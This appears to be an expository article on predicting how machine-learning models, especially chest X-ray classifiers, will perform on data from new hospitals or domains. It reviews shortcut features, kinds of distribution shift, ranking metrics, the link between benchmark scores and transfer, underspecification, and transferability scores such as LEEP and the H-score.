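# Forecasting how an AI model will perform in a new domain from its internal features

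## What a forecast about a new domain has to predict

A machine-learning model usually performs best on data similar to its training data. Its users often need it for other data, such as scans from another hospital, satellite images of another region, or text in a language that its training data barely covered. Someone then has to judge in advance whether the model will work there. The usual evidence is a benchmark score, meaning accuracy or a similar measure on a standard public test set. An alternative is to base the judgement on what the model computes internally.

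In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two image classifiers on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States to detect 14 findings, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. They then ran the classifiers on X-rays from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. The NIH images are the source data, which means the data a model learned from and held-out data of the same kind. Stanford and Hanoi are target domains, the new settings where the model has to work.

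One of the two classifiers, a network called DenseNet-121, turns each X-ray into a list of 1,024 numbers. Its last layer then computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each finding. The list is a representation, which is the set of numbers a model computes internally for an input, usually read from one layer. A feature is a property of the input that the representation encodes, such as the width of the heart relative to the chest. Features often correspond to directions, which means that some weighted sum of the numbers rises as the property gets stronger.

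Both networks were already trained to classify everyday photographs, and the researchers fine-tuned them on the NIH X-rays. Fine-tuning is the further training of a pre-trained model on data from the domain where it will be used. The researchers did not fine-tune the networks for Stanford or Hanoi.

Researchers often use a linear probe to find out what a representation encodes. They freeze the model, train a linear classifier on its representations, and see whether the classifier can predict a given property. If it can, the property can be read from the representation, but the model's own output may not depend on it.

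Some features, called shortcuts, predict the label in the source data but not in the target domain, so relying on them can hurt a model's performance there. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to identify the hospital system an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the image. If one hospital has more pneumonia than another, the token predicts pneumonia.

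DenseNet-121 performed well by one common measure, AUROC, when moved from the NIH data to data from Stanford and Hanoi. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with a finding above a randomly chosen one without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chapagai and colleagues found that the model's AUROC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 on the eight findings that the Stanford data also cover. On the ten findings they could compare in Hanoi, it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because panels of five radiologists had labelled the Hanoi images, while the NIH labels were text-mined from written reports.

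### Four questions

"Will it work there?" can mean four different things, and the literature often runs them together.

A buyer with several candidate models wants to know which will do best. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) describes the usual procedure: calculate a score that needs little compute for each candidate, sort the candidates by score, and compare the result with the reference ranking, which is the candidates' order by measured performance in the target domain. Most published methods only rank candidates. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of ten ways to predict performance on unfamiliar data, notes that only a few methods estimate accuracy itself. The others return a substitute that should rise and fall with accuracy, as do transferability scores, which rank models by their features on labelled target data.

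A hospital with one product on its shortlist needs to know how well that product will do in absolute terms, because it has no other products to rank it against. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) ran one commercial system at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria, using the manufacturer's default threshold. The share of true cases of consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) that it caught ranged from 43% to 86% across hospitals. These figures are rough, because one hospital had only 14 such cases and the spread was not statistically significant. The system correctly left 73% to 92% of healthy cases unflagged, a difference that chance does not easily explain. Losses can be much larger. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models that did well on held-out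 X-rays from their own sources lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems.

A radiologist cannot tell from a ranking or an average which of today's X-rays the model will get wrong. *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates forecasts for a whole task from forecasts for single inputs. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) treats finding safe and risky regions of input as a goal in its own right, but this is hard to do. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps of the image areas behind a decision could expose wrong decisions. Adding the heatmaps to a detector built on the model's own confidence never raised its AUROC by more than 0.011. Confidence alone helped modestly. Keeping the more confident half of the positive calls cut the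 share of false ones by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the site.

A forecast also has to predict which features the domain needs and the model lacks. In *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) planted small, faint patterns in X-rays, some of them imitating fine scarring or hazy lung tissue. They then trained linear probes to tell altered images from clean ones, using a single summary representation of each X-ray from each of five large image models. On the imitation scarring and haze, the probes reached AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.59. The same representations supported AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.91 on ordinary disease labels, so a disease benchmark would not have revealed this weakness.

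The signal was still present in part of each model. The models first compute a representation for every small patch of the image, and when the researchers probed only the patches that contained the pattern, detection was nearly perfect. The models lost the signal when they merged the patches into one summary, so what a model appears to lack depends on which representation one probes. Muthyala and colleagues stress that passing such a probe is necessary but not sufficient for finding small lesions. Later work approaches the same question with sparse autoencoders and circuits. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a representation as a few active units, each meant to stand for one feature. A circuit is the set of internal connections that carries out a given behaviour.

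### Kinds of shift

How hard these questions are depends on what changes between source and target. Write *x* for the input and *y* for the label.

A new domain can bring covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, P(*x*), changes but the chance of each label given the input, P(*y*|*x*), stays the same. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) names scanners from different manufacturers as a common cause. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives the example of a brain-tumour model developed on high-resolution research scans of mostly older patients. An ordinary clinic has weaker scanners, which changes the images, and younger patients, which changes both the brains and the mix of tumours.

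In other cases the label frequencies change, which researchers call prevalence shift. In the data of Zech and colleagues, 34.2% of X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Part of that gap came from looser labelling at Mount Sinai, so the meaning of the label had shifted too. Prevalence shift alone can make most alarms false. Across four hospitals, the commercial system that Basar and colleagues tested caught 84% of pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) and correctly cleared 87% of the other patients. If those two rates were the same at every hospital, about 76% of alarms would be right at the one where 32.9% of patients had an effusion, but only about 22% at the one where 4.3% did. The measured share of correct alarms ranged from 14% to 89%.

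Differences in disease prevalence between hospitals in the source data also encourage shortcuts. Zech and colleagues built training sets from equal numbers of NIH and Mount Sinai patients and varied only the share of pneumonia cases that came from each. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the network scored 0.739 on new data from those hospitals and 0.732 on data from Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, its score rose to 0.899 on new data from the original hospitals but fell to 0.641 on the Indiana data.

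The target domain may also contain new classes. A classifier with 14 outputs cannot identify a fifteenth disease, however good the images are. Wang and colleagues define a task partly by its set of labels, so under their definition a new class creates a new task. The model needs a new final layer and labelled examples to train it, and a forecast has to predict whether the existing representation already separates the new class from the old ones.

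In practice, a new domain often brings several of these changes at once. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) argue in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that detecting a shift is not enough, because the right remedy depends on its type.

### What data are available

Researchers who have labelled data from the target domain can run the model and count its errors. A forecast still saves work if every candidate model needs fine-tuning before a fair test. In the standard comparison that Singh and colleagues examine, researchers fine-tune 11 models under 20 combinations of settings each, for a total of 220 training runs on a single target dataset.

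Unlabelled data are the more common case. Castro and colleagues point out that images arrive in a working clinic without confirmed diagnoses, so nobody can compute accuracy directly. Methods that work without labels use the model's confidence, agreement between several models, or domain distance, which measures how far the target data lie from the source data in a representation. From unlabelled images alone, these methods can detect a change in P(*x*) but not in P(*y*|*x*).

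Sometimes there are no target data, so the forecast must rely on the model and its source data. Researchers then look for general properties that might be associated with robustness, such as outputs that stay stable when irrelevant details of the input change. In their survey, Yu and colleagues consider this the hardest of the three situations.

### How a forecast is graded

Pearson correlation measures how closely forecasts and outcomes follow a straight line, but a few extreme values can dominate it. In one of the *ODP-Bench* tests, Yu and colleagues found an R² (the square of the Pearson correlation for a straight-line fit) of 0.912, mostly because several very poor models widened the range of the data. The forecast ranked the full set of models much less accurately.

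Spearman correlation avoids this by comparing ranks. For *n* models without ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's forecast rank and its true rank. In that same test, ρ was only 0.475. A negative ρ means the forecast tends to rank worse models above better ones, as six of the ten methods in *ODP-Bench* did on a set of Stanford chest X-rays.

Kendall's tau compares two rankings by counting the pairs they order the same way and the pairs they order differently. If the true order of four models is A, B, C, D and a forecast orders them B, A, C, D, the forecast reverses A and B but orders the other five pairs correctly, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The last column of the table gives the weights for a second version of the measure.

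| Pair | Forecast agrees with true order? | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | no | 1.50 |
| A, C | yes | 1.33 |
| A, D | yes | 1.25 |
| B, C | yes | 0.83 |
| B, D | yes | 0.75 |
| C, D | yes | 0.58 |

Five pairs agree and one does not, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Tau runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Spearman's ρ for the same forecast is 0.8.

Someone who will use only the best model cares little about the order at the bottom. The weighted form therefore gives each pair the weight 1/(*r* + 1) + 1/(*s* + 1), where *r* and *s* are the true ranks of its two models, counted from zero. Dividing by the total weight keeps a perfect forecast's score at 1, and the forecast here scores 0.52. If the forecast had swapped C and D instead of A and B, plain tau would still be 0.67, but the weighted form would be 0.81.

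Absolute error is the gap between forecast and measured performance, and it is the only one of these measures that shows whether forecasts are too high or too low overall. Suppose the four models reach accuracies of 62%, 58%, 55% and 51%, and the forecast was 92%, 88%, 85% and 81%. Pearson, Spearman and both forms of tau all equal 1, even though every forecast is 30 points too high. Absolute error cannot be calculated for many methods, because their scores are not in units of accuracy. Singh and colleagues found that a difference of 0.09 in LogME, a popular transferability score, could correspond to an accuracy gap of either 2.5 points or 0.5 points on the same dataset.

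The X-ray classifiers from NIH show that a forecast can rank models correctly and still miss a failure that would matter in a clinic. DenseNet-121 had a higher average AUROC than the other classifier, a vision transformer, at NIH, at Stanford and in Hanoi, so a forecast that put it first would have been right at all three. But a clinic acts on yes-or-no calls, which need a threshold, and Chapagai and colleagues had set the thresholds on NIH data. For oedema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs, DenseNet-121 caught 42% of cases at NIH but only 0.8% (one of 121) at Stanford, where the transformer caught none. DenseNet-121 still ranked the Stanford patients reasonably well for oedema, with an AUROC of 0.83, but almost all those who had it scored below the threshold. The researchers recommend re-tuning thresholds on a local sample before use, which requires labels from the new hospital.

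## What benchmark scores already tell us

A forecast from internal features is worth making only if it is more accurate than a forecast from the model's benchmark score, which the developer has usually published. The best-known benchmark for image models is ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes. ImageNet accuracy is the share of test photographs for which the model's top-ranked class is correct.

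### Evidence that scores carry over

In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested how well 16 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, transferred to 12 other image datasets, with subjects such as food, birds, cars, aircraft and textures. When they trained linear probes on each network's second-to-last layer, ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the new datasets had a correlation of 0.99 across the networks. When they fine-tuned the networks instead, the correlation was 0.96. They computed both correlations on the log odds of accuracy, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because a gain of one point means more at 98% accuracy than at 50%.

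The 0.99 correlation came from 16 networks that Kornblith and his colleagues had trained themselves with the same settings, a condition buyers can rarely meet. When they probed the publicly released versions, the correlation was low and not statistically significant. They traced the difference to four training choices, including label smoothing, which teaches a model to be slightly less than certain. These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, but they affected performance on the 12 new datasets about as much as replacing the worst network with the best. Two models with almost the same ImageNet score can therefore have representations that differ greatly in their usefulness for a new task, although fine-tuning removed most of the difference.

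Unlike Kornblith's study, which gave networks new classes and new training data, *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) kept the classes fixed, changed the data and, in its main experiments, gave the models no further training. The team trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on source data against its accuracy in a target domain. The points often fell almost exactly on a line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, R² was 0.995 on a newly collected test set of the same kind. For 162 models that classify satellite images, R² was 0.984 on images from later years. Models trained for longer, on more data or with larger networks fell at different points on the same line.

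The line is straight only after a probit transformation, which replaces each accuracy with Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Miller and colleagues explain this with a simple case. Suppose there are two classes, *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, and the inputs of each class scatter around the point *y*μ with the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ is then right with probability Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖). In the new domain, μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the spread becomes γσ. Substituting these values gives:

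Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + β(θ·Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖)

Only the last term depends on the choice of classifier. With many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, so that term is close to zero and every classifier falls on a line with slope α/γ. If the slope is 0.7, source accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% correspond to target accuracies of 81.5%, 87.5% and 94.8%.

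The models keep the same order in the new domain, so a buyer can rank them without knowing the slope. Predicting how much performance they will lose requires the slope, which differs between domains. Estimating it takes labelled data from the new domain for several models, or a substitute such as the models' agreement on unlabelled data.

### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found no usable linear relationship between accuracy on the source data and accuracy at a new hospital on Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of breast cancer tissue from several hospitals. Models must decide whether a small patch of tissue contains tumour. Those that were right 95% of the time on held-out source data ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new hospital. Much of this variation remained when the researchers averaged each model over ten training runs, and when they started from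 networks already trained on ImageNet. Strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, only reduced the variation. The researchers attribute the shift between hospitals mostly to differences in how they stain and photograph tissue.

Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 images also weakened the relation, to an R² of 0.44. The simple model above predicts such a failure when a shift changes the pattern of variation among pixels and not just its size. To check that explanation, the researchers added noise with the same covariance as the images, and R² rose to 0.93. On photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, networks pretrained on ImageNet fell on one line (R² of 0.881) and networks trained from scratch fell more loosely on another (0.536), so a forecaster who used one group's slope would misjudge the other group.

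The relation can also reverse. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that wrong labels in the source data can be enough to cause this when the inputs also contain many nuisance features, which are unrelated to the label. A model has to use nuisance features to fit the wrong labels, so it makes mistakes where those features vary differently. The researchers proved a lower bound on the target-domain error of linear classifiers under these conditions. Label errors are common in medical data, including the text-mined labels of the NIH chest X-rays.

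### Data that did not come from the web

All 12 of Kornblith's datasets came from the web, as ImageNet did. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) fine-tuned 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from about 57% to 83%, on six datasets collected for practical purposes. Over the full range, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better on these datasets. Among networks above 70%, the ones a buyer would consider, most of the benefit disappeared. The last column of the table shows the fitted slopes as points gained on each dataset's own measure, scaled from 0 to 100.

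| Dataset | Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain per 10 points of ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech Camera Traps | identify animals | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| APTOS 2019 | grade diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Human Protein Atlas | locate proteins in cells | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| SIIM-ISIC | detect melanoma | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Cassava | identify leaf disease | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| EuroSAT | classify land cover from satellite | 0.05 | 0.0 |

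Low correlations alone would be weak evidence here, because excluding the poorer models narrows the range of scores and lowers any correlation. The small slopes do not have that weakness. On EuroSAT, the slope could be small because every network above 60% on ImageNet classified at least 98.5% of the images correctly, which left little room to improve. On the eye-disease task, better ImageNet performance did not bring improvement even though there was room for it. Larger images, extra data and more augmentation raised performance by at least 0.03 on a measure of agreement with clinicians that has a maximum of 1, and the winner of a public competition scored higher still.

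A dataset's visual similarity to ImageNet was a poor guide to how much ImageNet accuracy mattered for it. ImageNet accuracy mattered most for microscope images of proteins and hardly at all for cassava leaves, even though the leaf images are ordinary photographs. Fang and colleagues found that a network's average performance on the other five practical datasets was a better predictor. It improved the forecast for every dataset except EuroSAT, even after they accounted for ImageNet accuracy.

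Among newer models, ImageNet accuracy still predicts performance in new domains less well than it once did. In *BioBench*, Stevens (2025) tested 46 image models, including several trained on very large collections of web images and captions, on nine ecology tasks such as naming plants from pressed specimens and recognising animal behaviour in drone video. He trained linear probes on each model's representations. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variance in average performance, with a Spearman correlation of 0.55. Among models above 75% on ImageNet the correlation was 0.42, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 0.65, so it is uncertain whether the correlation really drops. Stevens estimates that when two of these models are compared, the one with the higher ImageNet score does worse on the ecology tasks about 30% of the time. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because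 his formula, (1 − ρ)/2, uses Spearman's ρ where Kendall's tau would give the exact share, and tau is usually smaller.

Two of his models, DINOv2 and AIMv2, both reach 86.7% on ImageNet but differ widely on other tasks. On pressed plants, DINOv2 scores 64.3 and AIMv2 48.3 on a measure that gives rare and common species equal weight. On videos of mammal behaviour, AIMv2 leads by 68.8 to 57.1. Neither model is better in general, and their ImageNet scores don't show which to choose for a given task.

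Medical models can diverge in a similar way even when trained for the right organ. *Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models* (2026) compares two prostate MRI models on five tasks. One had learned by reconstructing hidden parts of images and the other by telling images apart. Improvements were larger where the model's features changed less during fine-tuning, which suggests that a good match between pretraining and the new task helps. This measurement can't be used to forecast performance before fine-tuning, because it requires the fine-tuned model.

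A high benchmark score also doesn't guarantee that a model can detect unfamiliar inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) examines this in 56 image models trained with different methods. Up to an ImageNet accuracy of about 76%, more accurate models tended to be better at separating unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones (ρ = 0.38). Above that, the correlation was very slightly negative (ρ = −0.08).

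### Equal scores, different behaviour

The comparisons so far involve models that differ in design or training data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) removed those differences. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out source data. Similarly, when a system has more unknowns than equations, many solutions fit, and the equations provide no basis for choosing among them.

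Underspecification is a separate problem from shortcuts, which training favors in every model because they improve accuracy on the source data. With underspecification, a model that relies on the right features and one that relies on fragile features get the same score, and which one the developer gets depends on chance.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of training. They then ran stress tests, which evaluate a model on inputs chosen to probe a particular weakness. The 50 networks averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the results follow a normal distribution, the best and worst networks would differ by about half a point on the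 ordinary photographs and about 11 points on the pixelated ones.

Standard accuracy did not show which networks would perform well on corrupted images. For each type of corruption the researchers examined, the confidence interval for the correlation between standard accuracy and accuracy on the corrupted images included zero. The spread in accuracy also depended on the stress test, and was only 0.3 points for changes in brightness and 0.2 points on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions. A much larger model, pretrained on about 300 million images, was far more accurate under every corruption, but its accuracy still varied by 1.9 points when the contrast was very low.

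The same thing happened with a medical model meant for real use. The researchers fine-tuned a network ten times to detect diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random starting point, and tested the resulting versions on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The ten versions differed more on the new camera than on the standard test set, a gap unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.007), although only 287 images came from that camera. Two versions gave equally reliable probabilities on all four familiar cameras but clearly differed in reliability on the fifth.

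Miller's near-perfect lines are compatible with these results. His models covered a wide range of accuracies, and a score easily separates a poor model from a good one. D'Amour's models had nearly equal scores, as the candidates on a real shortlist often do. A forecast based on the source score alone would be almost the same for all 50 networks, even though their internal features may differ. Internal measurements might therefore help distinguish them, but D'Amour and colleagues did not test whether such measurements would have identified the more robust networks.

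### Matching abilities to demands

Internal analysis also has a stronger baseline to beat than the average score. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) predicts whether a language model will answer a particular question correctly, using only the question's text and the model's results on other questions.

Each question gets a rating from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling what other people believe. Five cover areas of knowledge, and the last two measure how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. A puzzle about where a child will look for a marble that someone has moved might rate 4 for modelling what other people believe and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number gives the chance that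 a random guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five human raters.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. To measure it, the researchers keep only the questions where no other demand is higher than the one being measured, plot the success rate at each level and fit a curve. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. Comparing a question's demands with a model's abilities gives a rough forecast and a reason for it. If a question demands level 4 on some scale and the model's ability there is 2, the model will probably fail, and its low ability on that scale is the likely cause.

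To make the forecasts, the researchers trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, for each of 15 language models. Each forest took the 19 numbers as input and predicted whether its language model would succeed or fail. The researchers compared this method with two alternatives. One was a random forest whose input was an average of standard word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the words in the question. The other was a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's full text.

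The table gives each predictor's AUROC for separating the questions a model got right from those it got wrong. The figures in brackets are calibration errors, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. All figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate models.

| Predictor's input | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 ratings of the question | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.04) |
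| Word embeddings | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.11) |
| Full text, fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.12) |

On new tasks, the ratings beat the fine-tuned model by only 0.02 in AUROC, but their advantage in calibration is larger. When the researchers withheld whole benchmarks, the gap in AUROC widened and the word embeddings became useless. Predicting from a model's average accuracy gives an AUROC of 0.5, because it assigns every question the same chance of success. Once the ratings existed, training the forest for one language model took four seconds on a laptop processor, while fine-tuning Llama took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

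Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version that *Nature* published in 2026, reports that these forecasts are about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly in the 2025 study, so always predicting that it would succeed would have been 71% accurate.

These results don't show whether internal measurements help, because neither alternative used any. The embeddings represented the question, not the state of the language model answering it. The tasks were also new only to the predictor, and the language models may have been trained on similar ones. A rare language or a new hospital is a harder test, because the data also differs from what the model itself was trained on.

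So far the scales cover only text, not images such as X-rays or satellite photos, and a single scale for applied knowledge covers medicine, law, farming and engineering. The set also has few questions that are too hard for strong models. OpenAI's o1, the best of the 15, answered 84% correctly, and the AUROC for predicting its results fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues propose adding harder questions and extending the scales.

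### When a benchmark score is enough

A benchmark score is enough to choose between models whose scores are far apart, if the models had similar training and the new data resemble the benchmark. A score from the same field is better than a general one, as Fang's practical datasets showed. Benchmark scores are not enough for choosing between models with nearly equal scores, for images from instruments or procedures that the benchmark does not cover, or for a decision about a single input. They also don't give the accuracy to expect in the new domain unless someone has measured other models' accuracy there.

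An internal measurement has to predict target accuracy better than the benchmark score does alone, and a high correlation with target accuracy doesn't prove this. Suppose a measurement has a correlation of 0.8 with target accuracy, and source accuracy has a correlation of 0.9 with both. The partial correlation, which removes the part that source accuracy explains, is then (0.8 − 0.9 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.9²), or about −0.05. The measurement correlates with target accuracy only because better models score higher on all three.

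*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) applies this correction to language models, for the same reason. The correction changed the conclusion in *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers under gradually increasing disturbances. Size appeared to make models robust, because larger ones lost less accuracy. But within one family of models, the correlation between size and accuracy on the disturbed images was −0.36 after the researchers removed the effect of source accuracy.

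## Scores computed from a labelled sample of the new domain

A transferability score is computed by running a model on labelled examples from the target domain, so unlike a benchmark score, it can change with the hospital, region or language where the model will be used. Suppose a hospital has ten candidate networks and 500 of its own X-rays with confirmed diagnoses. Carefully fine-tuning all ten networks could take more than a week. Transferability scores rank them in minutes from the representations they compute before any fine-tuning.

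### One pass through each model

The user freezes each candidate model, passes the labelled target examples through it once and stores each example's representation, usually from the second-to-last layer. A formula then computes a single score for the model from these representations and the labels, and the user fine-tunes only the few models with the highest scores.

Most of the time needed to compute a score goes into running the data through the model. *LogME* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compares the time needed to compute its score with the time needed to fine-tune the model. For ResNet-50 on a set of aircraft photographs, fine-tuning took 161,000 seconds, or about 45 hours, including the search for good settings. Computing the score took 50 seconds, 37 of which were spent extracting the representations. For a language model the saving was smaller, 1,157 seconds against 100,200, because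 running the text through the model took 1,130 seconds.

Even one pass per model takes substantial compute when there are many candidates, so Bolya, Mittapalli and Hoffman (2021), in *Scalable Diverse Model Selection for Accessible Transfer Learning*, gave each score at most 500 target images. A sample that small causes problems for several of the formulas below. In these formulas, *n* is the number of labelled target images, *f* is an image's representation, *d* is how many numbers *f* contains, *y* is the image's label and *C* is the number of classes. All logarithms are natural.

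### LEEP: predicting new labels from old classes

A classifier trained on ImageNet gives every image a probability for each of 1,000 everyday classes. Pneumonia isn't one of them, but the probabilities may still help identify it. If X-rays with pneumonia tended to get a high probability of "jellyfish" and healthy ones a high probability of "window screen", someone could guess the diagnosis fairly well from those probabilities alone. *LEEP* (Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to define a score called the log expected empirical prediction.

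Write *p*(*z*|*x*) for the probability that the model gives to source class *z* for image *x*. LEEP starts from a table with a row for each target label and a column for each source class:

P(*y*, *z*) = (1/*n*) Σ *p*(*z*|*x*ᵢ), summed over the images with label *y*

Dividing each cell by its column total gives P(*y*|*z*), the chance of a target label given a source class. These chances, weighted by an image's own source probabilities, imply a probability for its true label. LEEP is the average logarithm of that probability:

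LEEP = (1/*n*) Σᵢ log [ Σ_z P(*y*ᵢ|*z*) · *p*(*z*|*x*ᵢ) ]

Take four images and a model with two source classes. The model gives probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) to both images with label A and (0.2, 0.8) to both images with label B. The table is then:

| Target label | Source class 1 | Source class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Column total | 0.55 | 0.45 |

So P(A|1) is 0.45/0.55, or 0.818, and P(A|2) is 0.05/0.45, or 0.111. An image with label A gets a probability of 0.9 × 0.818 + 0.1 × 0.111 = 0.747 for its true label. The same calculation for an image with label B also gives 0.747, so LEEP is log 0.747, or −0.29. A model that gave every image (0.5, 0.5) would score log 0.5, or −0.69.

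Nguyen and colleagues proved that LEEP cannot exceed the average log-likelihood of the best new classifier trained on the frozen representations, if the classifiers considered include LEEP's own predictor. LEEP is therefore a pessimistic estimate of what retraining the last layer would achieve. The proof does not limit how far LEEP can fall below that log-likelihood, and it does not cover fine-tuning the whole network.

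LEEP has the weakness of depending on how confident the model's outputs are. A model that gave (0.6, 0.4) to the A images and (0.4, 0.6) to the B images would separate the labels just as completely as the model in the example. Yet its likelihood would be 0.52 and its LEEP −0.65, close to the value for a model whose outputs carry no information. *Transferability and Hardness of Supervised Classification Tasks* (Tran, Nguyen and Hassner, 2019) defined an older score, negative conditional entropy, which measures how well source labels determine target labels. It avoids LEEP's problem because, if each image's source label is the model's most probable class, both models get a perfect score. However, it discards all information about confidence.

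LEEP also depends on the old output layer, which fine-tuning replaces. Pándy, Agostinelli and colleagues point out in *Transferability Estimation using Bhattacharyya Class Separability* (2021) that two models with identical representations but different output layers get different LEEP scores.

LEEP scores are also hard to compare across domains, because the score for uninformative outputs depends on how many classes there are and how common each one is. Uninformative outputs score −0.69 on two equally common classes but −4.61 on 100. If one class makes up 90% of the sample and the other 10%, they score −0.33, almost as high as the useful model in the example. *Newer is not always better* (Ibrahim, Ponomareva and Mazumder, 2021) corrects for this by dividing LEEP by the entropy of the target labels, −Σ P(*y*) log P(*y*), and adding 1. The useful model then scores 0.58 and an uninformative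 one scores 0. The correction doesn't change the ranking of several models on a single target sample, because the labels are the same for every model.

*Ranking Neural Checkpoints* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2020) introduced N-LEEP, a version of LEEP that does not depend on the old output layer. It first compresses the target representations with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which they vary most. It then fits a Gaussian mixture, a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters, with five clusters for each target class. The probability that an image belongs to each cluster replaces *p*(*z*|*x*), and the rest of the calculation is the same. N-LEEP therefore works for models trained without labels, which have no source classes. The user has to choose the number of clusters and the degree of compression, but rankings stayed fairly stable when Li and colleagues varied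 both.

### H-score: how much of the variation lies between classes

Suppose models P and Q each reduce an image to one number. P gives 1 and 3 to two images of class A, and 5 and 7 to two images of class B. Q gives the same numbers to the A images, but 3 and 5 to the B images. P separates the classes better, and the H-score measures how much better.

When each image has a single number, the H-score is the share of the variance that lies between the classes. For P, the total variance is 5. Replacing each value with its class mean (2 or 6) leaves a variance of 4, so the H-score is 4/5. For Q, the same calculation gives 1/2.

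Bao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Transferability in Task Transfer Learning*, a paper they first presented in 2019, define the score for representations of any length:

H = tr[ cov(*f*)⁻¹ · cov(E[*f*|*y*]) ]

Here cov(*f*) is the covariance matrix of the representations, cov(E[*f*|*y*]) is the covariance matrix after each representation is replaced by its class mean, and tr adds up the diagonal. Multiplying by the inverse of cov(*f*) keeps two features that carry the same information from counting twice. The highest possible score is *C* − 1.

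Bao and colleagues derived the formula as an approximation to the lowest loss a classifier could reach with the representation. The approximation is exact only if the layers added in fine-tuning are linear. It also assumes that the input and the label depend on each other only weakly, although a classifier is most useful when that dependence is strong. *PACTran* (2022) adds that the H-score is optimal for a least-squares loss, which people rarely use to train classifiers.

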